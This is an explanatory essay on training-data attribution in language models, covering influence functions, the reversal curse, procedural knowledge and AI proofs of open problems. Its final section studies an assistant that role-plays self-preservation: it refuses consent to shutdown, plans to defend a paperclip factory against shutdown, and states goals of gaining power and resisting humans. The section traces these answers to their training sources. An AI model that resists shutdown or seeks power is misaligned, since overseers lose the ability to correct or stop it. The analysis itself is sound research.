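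The researchers chose which texts to display and did not always take the highest-ranked ones. For the clips problem, they skipped five of the small model's texts that only repeated words such as "add". Their filter against passages that get their scores from a few tokens could also affect the comparison by removing single-word matches, so some of the large model's word matches may be missing from the published lists.

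### Whether the large model's matches are real

A text that shares no words with the query may be irrelevant. When Grosse and colleagues ranked texts for the 810-million-parameter model by comparing gradients without a curvature correction, the top texts had no noticeable relationship to the query. The large model's lists are interesting because readers can see a connection. The researchers hired crowdworkers who knew nothing about the experiment to summarize the top few texts for seven queries and explain how they related to the query. The workers found most of the texts relevant, but they saw no random texts for comparison, and people who are asked to find connections are good at finding them.

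To check the scores, the researchers compared EK-FAC with the quantity it approximates, but only in models of up to 810 million parameters. They did not repeat the comparison for the 52-billion-parameter model, where they used a coarser approximation to save memory. The coarser version lost only a little accuracy in the 810-million-parameter model, and large errors would be more likely to bring up unrelated texts than 50 pieces of satire. The trend is therefore probably real, but the most abstract matches come from the model whose scores were checked least directly.

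The method might also have failed to find copies in larger models, which would make their influential texts look more abstract than they are. But the scans for famous quotations found near-copies at every model size, which counts against this explanation. Grosse and colleagues also looked for copying in many of the assistant's ordinary answers, this time with the keyword filter. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or following a paragraph's flow of ideas. They add that the model may have memorized texts in subtler ways that they could not detect.

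### How many texts carry the influence

Influence is very uneven in models of every size. For most queries, the highest scores follow a power law, so extreme scores are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For three queries, including one about the composition of water, the fitted curve has an infinite standard deviation, so a longer search would probably keep finding passages with much higher scores than any before.

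In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of 10 million passages, the top 1% is 100,000 passages, so even at 52% each would account for about 0.0005% on average. Most texts hardly affect a given answer, but those that do are again too numerous for the answer to be spliced together from a few of them. Grosse and colleagues call the top 1%'s share a crude measure because it ignores negative scores, and they suspect it understates how concentrated the influence is.

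In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found a similar distribution when they traced influence on parts of a model instead of on its outputs. They studied induction heads, the components that copy earlier parts of the prompt, in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. The top 10% of training samples accounted for up to half of the positive influence on the heads. Many of these samples were repetitive, such as XML files or the same few letters repeated.

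When Chen and colleagues retrained without the most influential samples, the heads appeared later, and when they duplicated those samples, the heads appeared sooner. Removing random samples had almost no effect. But the heads eventually became about equally strong even without the most influential samples, and they still developed to some extent when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the training samples. The most influential texts sped up the learning, but the model could learn the same thing more slowly from many other texts.

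This result parallels that of Grosse and colleagues but does not replicate it, because it concerns the growth of particular components in very small models. It still shows why concentrated influence is poor evidence for retrieval. Removing the top 10% of texts only delayed the ability, whereas it should have destroyed the ability if the model were looking up its answer in those texts.

### Words at the edges of the network, subjects in the middle

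A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the one below. An influence score is the sum of a part from each layer, so Grosse and colleagues could see where influence arises in the 52-billion-parameter model. They averaged over 50 queries and the 500 most influential texts for each, and found that the lower, middle and upper layers contributed almost equally, though individual queries differed a good deal. Most of the influence came from the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and from the middle layers for arithmetic, code, translation and queries where the assistant played the role of a dangerous AI. The smallest model showed roughly the same pattern, but less consistently.

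They then re-ranked the 10,000 highest-scoring texts for a query, counting only one third of the layers at a time. For the inflation query, the upper layers favoured a text about India's Consumer Price Index, and the lower layers favoured a monthly report on the American one. The middle layers favoured a list of economic indicators, such as the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence, that never mentions the Consumer Price Index. A query about an AI's goals gave a similar result.

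This division makes sense, because the lower layers start from the words of the prompt and the upper layers have to predict a particular next word. A single model can therefore match texts by wording in some layers and by subject in others. Many earlier researchers calculated influence only for the final layer to save computation, so their results probably overstate how much a model relies on shared words. However, Grosse and colleagues showed only one text per third of the network, for two queries, so few published examples support the contrast between layers.

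### Influence across languages

If a model only matches wording, English texts should have little influence on its answers in Turkish, except through shared names and numbers. Grosse and colleagues tested this with two queries, one that completes "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen" and one in which the assistant objects to a shutdown. For each model, they found the ten English texts that most influenced each query in English. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same texts influenced the translations.

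The English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. People cite this result when they say that large models generalize across languages, but it comes from only two queries, two languages and ten texts per query for each model. The researchers tested influence in only one direction, from English to the other languages, and presented the results as shades of colour instead of numbers.

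Because each model had its own ten texts, the result for the shutdown query largely repeats the earlier finding about shared wording. The small model's texts for this query shared little with it except English words, so they could hardly have influenced a Korean translation, which contains none of those words. The water query is more informative, because an English sentence stating the composition of water should help in Turkish if the model stores the fact in a form that does not depend on the language.

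Better evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity instead of its training data. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognizable concept. Many features, including ones for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages, while others determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "small" with that for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the appropriate language. Anthropic also reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model.

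These experiments are stronger evidence than the influence scores in one respect, because the researchers changed the shared features and saw the answer change. They used a different method and a newer model than Grosse and colleagues, and the two sets of results agree on the effect of size. The experiments also fit the pattern version well, because an operation like "give the opposite" works on whatever word and language the prompt supplies.

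Facts transfer between languages less reliably than such operations do. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) found that larger models knew more facts in most languages but were no more consistent across languages. The models tested were small by current standards. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models with questions about topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. Models that could answer in the language of the article often failed in the others.

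A model can therefore use the same concept of a city or a birthplace across languages and still be unable to recall in Turkish a fact that appeared only in Korean in its training data. Part of what the model stores about a fact seems to remain tied to the language it learned the fact in. This is closer to the fuzzy version than the experiments on opposites suggest.

### When the order of the words is reversed

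One of Grosse and colleagues' findings goes against the trend towards abstraction. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the first president before Washington's name. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers wrote their own training sentences and calculated how much each would influence a query about an invented country. The query's prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and its completion was "Zorald Pfaff".

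Rewordings of this fact kept their influence as long as the name came last. Sentences without the name had almost no influence, and changing the meaning reduced it. These results suggest sensitivity to meaning, but influence also depended on word order. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence than the same fact in the original order. Its remaining influence did not change when the researchers deleted everything about the presidency, so it must have come from the name alone. In effect, the model learned from the sentence that the name exists, but nothing that would help it identify the president. A test with an invented substance, "gleem", gave the same result.

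The effect also occurs in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential texts gave the English first. When the researchers swapped the order of each pair of sentences in one of these texts, its influence score fell from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. They report that the scores of these texts generally fell by at least a factor of ten, more than in this example. The pattern held at every model size.

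Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on layers. A model reads a prompt starting from its lower layers but works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. When it trains on a sentence that begins with Washington's name, it processes the name and learns to predict the presidency. To answer the query, it must process the presidency and predict the name. Since the layers have separate parameters, changing how the model reads a name does not directly change how it predicts that name.

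The word-order result supports a narrower kind of retrieval, in which the model matches the preceding text and returns what came next. The literal lookup that Khandelwal and colleagues built would behave just like the language model here. It stores each context together with the word that followed it, so a sentence that begins with Zorald Pfaff's name doesn't help it end another sentence with that name. Document search is a poor model of this behavior, because a search by keyword or by meaning would return both sentences about Pfaff.

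### The reversal curse

Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes to a finished model, so Grosse and colleagues warned that real training might still teach a model to reverse facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and then asked for A given B. The models gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so the approximations in influence functions do not explain the failure.

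Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in facts that models had learned from the web. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, models that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, often cannot name her son. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) recounts that the failure occurred regardless of model size. But models can usually reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the difficulty is in recalling the fact from the parameters, not in the logic of reversing it.

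The usual shorthand for the problem, that a model learns "A is B" but not "B is A", can be misleading. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more careful definition. Suppose the training text states that A stands in relation R to B, written A R B. A fair test asks for A given B and the inverse relation:

A R B (learned) → B R⁻¹ A (tested)

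If R is "is the mother of", then R⁻¹ is "is the child of". Swapping only the names may produce a false statement. For example, every whale is a mammal, but not every mammal is a whale. A model that reversed every sentence it read would make many mistakes, so it is sometimes right not to reverse one.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses controlled experiments to test whether models fail to reverse facts because they do not understand inverse relations or because they learn facts in the order they read them. The results favour the second explanation. When the training data contained both orders, the models became almost equally accurate in both directions. This probably explains why the failure is hard to notice with famous facts, which the web states in both orders.

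Researchers have also tried changing how models train. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that predict text from left to right. Other methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in using the text on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two such methods on four sets of reversal tests. The methods helped only if training explicitly required the model to predict the name that would later be the answer. Even then, the researchers found little evidence that the model had formed a single representation of the fact, and its internal activity looked more as if it had stored the two directions separately.

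Ordinary training on one-directional text still produces the reversal curse, though developers can reduce it. If Coda-Forno and colleagues are right, the remedies work by giving the model a second entry to look up, which is good evidence that models retrieve single facts. That evidence does not extend easily to the parody or the binary search, where the influential texts contained no answer that the model could have stored in either order.

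### Two readings of the same results

Researchers cite Grosse and colleagues for opposite conclusions, sometimes in the same paper. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, cite them in the introduction for the claim that surface-level structure largely drives influence, and later write that Grosse and colleagues observed surface features "rather than semantic content". But when they discuss the limits of their own small models, they cite the same study as evidence that influence becomes more abstract as models grow.

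Grosse and colleagues themselves give the second reading, and their results for the 52-billion-parameter model support it. The first is accurate for their smallest model, the lower and upper layers of their largest one, and the experiments on word order, but it is wrong as a summary of the whole study. The results on small models were still the relevant ones for Sindlinger and colleagues, because their models were less than half the size of Grosse and colleagues' smallest.

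Their own results show a slight shift towards abstraction within that range. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", the top-ranked sentences for models trained on more text included fewer with a reflexive pronoun and more with related constructions. Results for the other three constructions changed little. The models also generalized more between some other words than between reflexive pronouns. For words such as "anymore", about 30% of the relevant top-ranked sentences contained a different word of the same type, such as "ever".

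In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that small models only match words. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. One test pair contrasts "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" with a version ending in "herself". To prefer the correct sentence, a model has to connect the pronoun with "adults" rather than "Victoria", which is closer.

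For each phenomenon, the researchers ranked every training sentence by its EK-FAC influence on such preferences. They set aside the sentences that their filters identified as direct examples of the phenomenon, then retrained the models without the 60,000 most influential of the rest. This lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, which suggests that the models had learned from more than direct examples. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary, as ranked by BM25, lowered accuracy less.

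The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random sentences did, with BM25 scores 1.15 to 1.33 times as high. But they met some or all of the structural conditions for the phenomenon a median of 4.7 times as often. Their effect was also fairly specific, since removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by only 0.3.

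These models were less than a tenth of the size of Grosse and colleagues' smallest, yet their influential texts resembled the queries more in structure than in wording. The choice of queries probably explains the difference. Dai and colleagues measured each training sentence's effect on the preference for a correct sentence over an almost identical incorrect one, which cancels out most of the shared vocabulary. They also combined hundreds of such pairs for each phenomenon and removed the direct examples. Grosse and colleagues measured the probability of one long answer, including every unusual name in it. A small model can have learned abstract grammar and still be influenced most by a text about Nickelback when the query mentions Nickelback.

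Part of the apparent change with size may therefore come from the choice of query. A large model already predicts common phrases and names well, so a text that repeats them can add little, and texts with more general similarities to the query can rank highest. That would be a real change in what the model learns from additional text, but it would not mean that abstract patterns first appear at 52 billion parameters. Comparing contrasting answers in models of several sizes would help separate these explanations.

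No one seems to have replicated the size comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Grosse and colleagues used four models from 2022. Chen and colleagues applied their method to the more recent 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, but they traced internal components and did not retrain at that scale. Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was, since the dattri-LLM project has run EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters. A full replication would also need a family of models in several sizes and access to their training text, which most developers do not publish.

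## Looking up facts and applying procedures

Lookup seems to explain a model's recall of single facts better than its ability to write a parody or a binary search. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this contrast by comparing the training texts behind factual answers with those behind simple mathematics. They conclude that models reason using procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do a kind of task, in a way unlike retrieval.

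They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that Cohere had pretrained on the same text. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Half of the mathematical questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The rest were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. The researchers chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time when writing out their steps.

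They then used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining passages, or about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer, including the written steps. They drew the passages from every stage of pretraining and applied no keyword filter. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the information in the answer:

influence per nat = influence score / −log P(answer | question)

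A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.5, that answer contains 0.69 nats.

### One fact and one slope

One factual question was "What is the tallest mountain in the world and how tall is it?" For the smaller model, the most influential of the 5 million passages was a trivia list that includes a question about the highest mountain and gives Everest's height in metres and feet. The passages ranked fourth, sixth and seventh also contained the answer, as did a Portuguese news story about a 19-year-old climber, so the match did not always depend on English wording. The trivia list ranked in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions, and it also answers one of the others, about the largest ocean.

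A slope question asks how steeply a line rises between two points:

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

To find the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19), the larger model wrote out the formula, put in the numbers and got (19 − 62) / (95 − 94) = −43. Influential passages for such questions included a JavaScript function that calculates the slope from any two points and a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is the formula, neither of which gives the slope of a particular line.

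The model followed the same steps for (90, 20) and (94, 64) and got 44 / 4 = 11. The 5 million influence scores for these two questions had a correlation of 0.89, so passages that made one answer more probable generally did the same for the other. Passages showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. In the larger model, eight of these passages appeared a total of 51 times.

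### How large the contrast is

The 500 most influential passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they contained the answers to all the steps in two cases for the smaller model and none for the larger. (Ruis and colleagues also give the smaller model's figure as 7.4%, which would be three questions.)

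These results would mean little unless the sample contained the mathematical answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found passages in it that answered a step but did not rank in the top 500. For (5 + 4) × 2, for example, a passage containing "4+5=9" ranked 2,140th.

The contrast is smaller when counting passages instead of questions. For the smaller model, the researchers found 43 passages that answered a step of a mathematical question, and 9 of them ranked in the top 1,000. They found 73 passages that answered a factual question, and 35 of those ranked in the top 1,000. For the larger model, the counts were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17. Part of the original gap therefore comes from counting a mathematical question as answered only if the top passages covered every step.

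Individual passages also had less influence per nat on mathematical answers than on most factual ones, and their influence varied less between questions. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models rely less on each document when they reason, but their control questions weaken this inference. One control states the height of a mountain on the invented planet Zog and then asks for it, so the model has no fact to recall. Yet influence per nat was higher and more variable for the controls than for the mathematical questions.

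Dividing by information also does not fully correct for how well a model has learned something. In the toy model of a repeated line, one more copy scores about 0.25 per nat when the training set contains one copy, and about 0.008 when it contains 100. Small sums are extremely common in training text, so they would probably produce low scores even if the model looked up the answers.

Code was over-represented among the influential passages for mathematics. Passages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as in a random sample, and other code about twice as often. But code was also over-represented among passages that made the answers less likely, and among the influential passages for control questions that required no reasoning. The rankings therefore do not establish that code teaches models to reason.

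*MathaMAGICal* (2026) provides more direct evidence about code. It trained small models on either code or web text, then on arithmetic for 800 steps. The model that began with code solved 130 of 200 new problems, and the one that began with web text solved 26. Yet deleting code from the arithmetic stage did no more harm than deleting random text. Training on code had prepared the model to learn arithmetic, and an attribution method that examined only the arithmetic stage would have missed this. Most of these experiments used a single training run.

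### Shared procedure or shared format

The correlations are the main evidence that the models use procedural knowledge. However, answers to two slope questions usually share a layout as well as a method. Ruis and colleagues tried to separate the two with control questions that state the answer, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" In the smaller model, influence scores for real slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 with each other, but only 0.05 with scores for these controls. Similar wording in the questions therefore explains little of the effect.

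But the control also produces a different kind of answer, without a calculation set out in steps, so it does not rule out an effect of the answer's layout. Some individual pairs suggest that layout matters a good deal:

| Pair of questions | What the two answers share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two slopes with different numbers | Procedure and layout | 0.89 |
| Two slopes that both equal −22 | Procedure, result and most of the layout | 0.55 |
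| The symbol for gold and the name of a housefly larva | A short sentence ending in a quoted word | 0.63 |
| The number of children on a bus and of marbles in a jar, both stated in the question | A short sentence repeating the number | 0.38 |

The researchers also counted how many of the 190 pairs of questions within each type of problem had a higher correlation than any pair combining that type with an unrelated question. For slopes, the count was 138 in the larger model and 120 in the smaller one. It was 84 for two-step sums and only 34 for linear equations. Ruis and colleagues accept that superficial features mostly explain the result for linear equations, so slopes are their main evidence. The worked examples in *MathaMAGICal* raise the same problem, because they matched the format of the test and their influence reflected both arithmetic and formatting. A better control would keep the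 layout and change the procedure, for instance by asking for the midpoint of the same two points.

The scores also cover whole answers, which are mostly words such as "change in y". Ruis and colleagues report that the particular numbers hardly affected the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers, which their method treats as fixed, might supply the numbers. If so, the rankings mostly reflect how a model learned to set out a slope calculation, and less how it got −43. Yu and colleagues found a bias against texts that state well-learned facts, which could add to this problem.

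### The sample and the fine-tuned models

Ruis and colleagues consider the opposite explanation, that the models rely on rare passages the sample missed. They reply that the top-ranked passages are clearly relevant, that the correlations are strong but mostly absent for the controls, and that many answers to steps were in the sample but were not influential. They also think a model is unlikely to depend on rare texts for such simple arithmetic.

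The number of possible questions is another reason to doubt that the models look up whole answers. With whole-number coordinates from 1 to 99, there are 99⁴, or about 96 million, ways to choose the four numbers in a slope question. The training text probably contains at most a small fraction of these questions, yet the models solved at least 80% of the ones they were given. There are fewer than 10,000 ways to subtract one such number from another, and the web probably contains nearly all of them. A model could therefore apply a general procedure and look up the result of each step. In *MathaMAGICal*, arithmetic depended on both worked examples and basic facts.

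Ruis and colleagues also combined two versions of each model. They took the answers and their gradients from the fine-tuned version, and the passages' gradients and the curvature from the version before fine-tuning. This assumes that fine-tuning does not change the relevant curvature, and it ignores the fine-tuning data. They reply that fine-tuned models follow instructions much better, and that earlier studies found fine-tuning mainly enhances existing abilities. This reply is reasonable for the ability to calculate a slope, but weaker for the layout of the answer, which fine-tuning examples may well have taught.

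When the two models answered the same question, the correlation between their influence scores averaged only 0.02, although they had learned from the same pretraining text. A passage's influence on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its influence on the other, which makes it harder to generalize from any one ranking. Ruis and colleagues connect the low correlation with the finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related texts. They had checked EK-FAC by retraining fine-tuned models without the top-ranked texts, but repeating that check with pretraining data would have taken too much computation.

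The study gives good evidence that the models did not look up complete solutions, and moderate evidence that they learned a general procedure for slopes. It does not establish how they found the result of each step. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* cites 2025 work by Wang and colleagues for a similar contrast between memorization-like support for knowledge and generalization-like support for reasoning.

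*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) tested the value of procedures without influence scores. It gave models either factual notes, such as definitions and theorems, or procedural notes, such as plans and ways to check a solution. Both helped, but the procedural notes generally helped more. This suggests that missing plans often limit models more than missing facts do, although a note in the prompt is not the same as a text in the training data.

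### Common problems and altered problems

The best evidence for retrieval comes from studies of reasoning failures. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that many of these studies find that success depends on how often similar problems occur in the training data. A model that had fully mastered a procedure should do equally well on common and rare cases, because a calculation is no harder when few people have written about it.

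*Formula-One Prompting* (2026) cites earlier studies with this result and extends the idea to problem-solving methods. The researchers searched eight collections of web text for phrases associated with different methods. In one collection of 16.7 trillion tokens, phrases typical of writing down equations first were 121 times as common as phrases typical of writing a program. This fits their finding that models gave better answers when asked for equations first, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

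Such results favour the fuzzy version of the retrieval picture if accuracy depends on how often a particular problem or its numbers occur in the training data, and the pattern version if it depends on how often a method occurs. A system that generalizes would also improve with more examples, so a frequency effect alone does not show retrieval of either kind.

Altered problems allow a more direct test, as when Kambhampati's group renamed the blocks. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) looked for signs that four small models had memorized MATH and GSM8K, two standard sets of math problems. On MATH, their contamination scores ranged from 26.3% to 70.8%, compared with 14.8% for an older model. The researchers then used a version of GSM8K with almost the same wording but redefined arithmetic operators, and every model scored 0%. They conclude that the models solve many of the original problems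 by memorization. The result is strong evidence that the models had stored text from the problems, but a model that has stored a problem may still calculate its answer.

*MemoReason* (2026) tested models on questions about documents, replacing familiar names and other details with fictitious ones. When the replacement changed the correct answer, all the models did worse. Accuracy fell by about 10% on questions that required an inference, and by 4.7% to 7.2% on arithmetic questions for the six models with a significant drop. When the correct answer stayed the same, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 percentage points to a gain of 1.5. Familiar material evidently helps, but the losses are much smaller than one would expect if the models were simply returning stored answers.

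Newer and larger models seem less sensitive to wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged. The leading models mostly coped, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Some open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The failures do not necessarily mean that a model had relied on memory, because some came from trouble reading the disrupted text. The successes do not rule out memory either, because a model that recognized a problem could still have recalled its unchanged answer.

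*ReverseMath* (2026) avoids this difficulty by keeping a problem's context but asking for a different quantity, so that repeating the original answer would be wrong. It also cites earlier work suggesting that memorization and reasoning can coexist in one model, which makes them hard to separate by accuracy alone. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) tested how easily misleading information changed the answers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and found that they used both recall and reasoning. Models fine-tuned on solutions written by other models relied more on recall, while models trained by rewarding good answers relied more on their written reasoning. The training method used after pretraining can therefore shift the balance between the two.

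Both can appear in one response. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas disguised a published passage about American law with nonsense words. Gemini recovered the rule that federal law overrides state law, but replaced the original example, about labels for hearing aids, with one about cigarette warnings. The researchers never saw any model recover the hearing-aid example. The passage may have been in the training data, so Gemini might have been able to retrieve that example, but it apparently rebuilt a typical one instead.

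### Problems with no known solution

Even a heavily altered version of a known problem may resemble something in the training text. But the training text contains no complete solution to an open mathematical problem for a model to retrieve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The systems had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

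Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of the two concerns prime numbers. Take a set of n whole numbers, add each pair of different members, and list the primes that divide any of the sums. For the set {1, 3, 5}, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, and the primes are 2 and 3. Erdős and Turán proved in 1934 that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra made four attempts, including extra ones outside the benchmark, and proved each time that it must. Its best proof showed growth at least as fast as √n. Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs contain three distinct arguments, which is hard to explain if the model was repeating one stored proof.

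Astra solved three more of the conjectures in the extra attempts, some of which had larger budgets. Epoch AI's progress page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, with or without AI. None of the systems tested by then had training data from after June 2026, so they could not have learned these solutions.

These results refute the claim that models can only return stored answers, but not the claim that they retrieve procedures, as another of Astra's proofs shows. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, open since 1962, is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. A tree is a connected graph without loops. According to the conjecture, any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points.

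Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Suppose a graph has m lines. Put its points in some order, v₁ to vₙ, and count the points that a line joins to v₁. Over all possible orders, the total is

2m × (n − 1)!

because each line has two ends, and each end comes first in (n − 1)! orders. The proof then shows, by induction, that for any tree T with k points this total is at most

C(T) + (k − 2) × n!

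where C(T) counts cases in which the graph contains a copy of T. If the graph contains no copy, C(T) is zero. Then 2m × (n − 1)! is at most (k − 2) × n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2, as the conjecture requires.

Counting in two ways and induction are standard techniques, and Astra's training text must have contained many examples of both. Only the choice of what to count appears to be new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out more generally that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, so experts need time to judge how much is new.

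The systems could also search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, which let them literally look up techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom report that access to such a collection made no difference on a separate benchmark of open conjectures.

### What the pattern version still rules out

If every new proof counts as a recombination of stored patterns, the pattern version of the claim doesn't predict what a model can solve. Mathematicians also build proofs from known ideas, so the description would fit them too. To be testable, the claim has to specify what a model can't do with its patterns.

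A model might be limited to selecting a single stored procedure and filling in the details, as in Chollet's original account. It could then calculate slopes it has never seen, but it couldn't produce solutions that require a new combination of procedures. The Erdős–Sós proof appears to be such a solution. Chollet's later account allows for it, because in that account a system combines programs while working on a task.

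That looser version still implies that a model can't use a technique its training text never demonstrated. Researchers could test this by removing every example of a technique from the training text, retraining the model, and checking whether it rediscovers the technique when a problem needs it. This would be feasible with small models and simple procedures. For a model like Astra, outsiders lack the training data, and experts may disagree about whether a technique is new.

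Astra's failures are weak evidence for any such limit. Across all of Epoch AI's runs, Astra completed two to five attempts at each of 56 conjectures that it did not solve, 172 attempts in total. These repeated failures would be expected if the problems needed techniques that Astra did not have, but writing a proof in Lean is also a large task in itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took up 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof used. A system could therefore find the right argument and still run out of money before it finished the Lean proof.

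## Where a model's talk of survival and goals comes from

When an assistant says it wants to survive, many people conclude that it cares about surviving, so it matters where the statement came from. Grosse and colleagues traced three such answers from an early AI research assistant at Anthropic, which was built on a different model from Claude. The assistant played the part of a dangerous AI in many situations, though it often added that the scenario was unrealistic or unethical.

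### Three answers and their sources

In the shutdown query, a user says that an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would "prefer to continue existing".

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text is a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. Hal, a spaceship's computer, is counting down to ignition while the crew prepare to leave it behind, and one of them keeps his hand near a cutoff switch. Grosse and colleagues write that Hal pleads with the crew to stay, but in the passage they print, Hal only says it is sorry that they can't stay and asks why. Nobody asks for Hal's consent, and Hal doesn't refuse anything. The clearest overlap in wording is "I enjoy", which Hal says about working with people and the assistant says about living.

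The second text, which doesn't involve a computer, describes a man lying in a desert, close to dying of thirst and staring at a snake. He resolves to face his end bravely, then drinks some wiper fluid from his pocket and tries to speak.

The smallest model's top 20 texts include a history of the Anglican church in America after the Revolution and a news report about an Israeli coalition that had "no right to continue existing". All 20 share short runs of words with the query, but their subjects have little or no connection to it.

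The large model's top ten are more mixed than the first two suggest. In five, the speaker is a machine or an alien, such as a household assistant that won't unlock the front door for its owner. One of these is a file of stock chatbot replies, such as "I have no fear", which is nearly the opposite of what the assistant expressed. Others seem to match by wording, as in the small model. A text attacking an American intelligence report quotes "dependence on the continuation of", while the assistant says that its existence "depends on the continuation of" the experiment. In a legal argument about organ donation and abortion, the main issue is consent. Two more, a conversation between geometric shapes and a story about a cheated car dealer, have no obvious connection.

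The paperclips query is a request for a plan to make many paperclips, with an instruction that the assistant think like "a superintelligent goal-directed agent". The plan is to acquire resources, build an automated factory, defend it against attempts to shut down production, and continue until the resources run out. The scenario comes from a well-known thought experiment in which an AI does enormous damage by pursuing a harmless goal without limit. For the smallest model, the top text has a score of 0.910 and is little more than the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times.

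In the superintelligence query, the user only asks, "What are your goals?" The assistant replies that it wants to become superintelligent, gain power and resources, and defend itself against humans and other hostile agents. The text shown for the largest model, with a score of 0.088, argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead. The text shown for the smallest model, with a score of 0.229, comes from a jumble of advice about Minecraft servers and describes a game about collecting resources and staying alive, in which you "defend yourself against the environment and other hostile players". Of the texts printed for these three queries, this is the closest to a source that the fuzzy version of the retrieval picture would predict, because the model only had to change the players into agents.

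Grosse and colleagues report that the largest model's top texts for the last two queries were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. The five texts they print for the paperclips query fit that description loosely. Three discuss AI systems whose goals or motives could conflict with ours, one of them in a review of a computer game about paperclips. The other two are a paper on whether we live in a computer simulation and an interview about abolishing suffering. Crowdworkers judged relevance for seven other queries but not for these three queries, so the connections described here are the researchers' own judgments.

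### Imitation or planning

A model that talks about survival and goals might be stitching phrases together without regard to their meaning. It might have learned how certain characters tend to behave without learning why. Or it might be simulating a character in psychological detail and working out how to achieve the character's aims, though Grosse and colleagues considered this last possibility implausible for models of the time.

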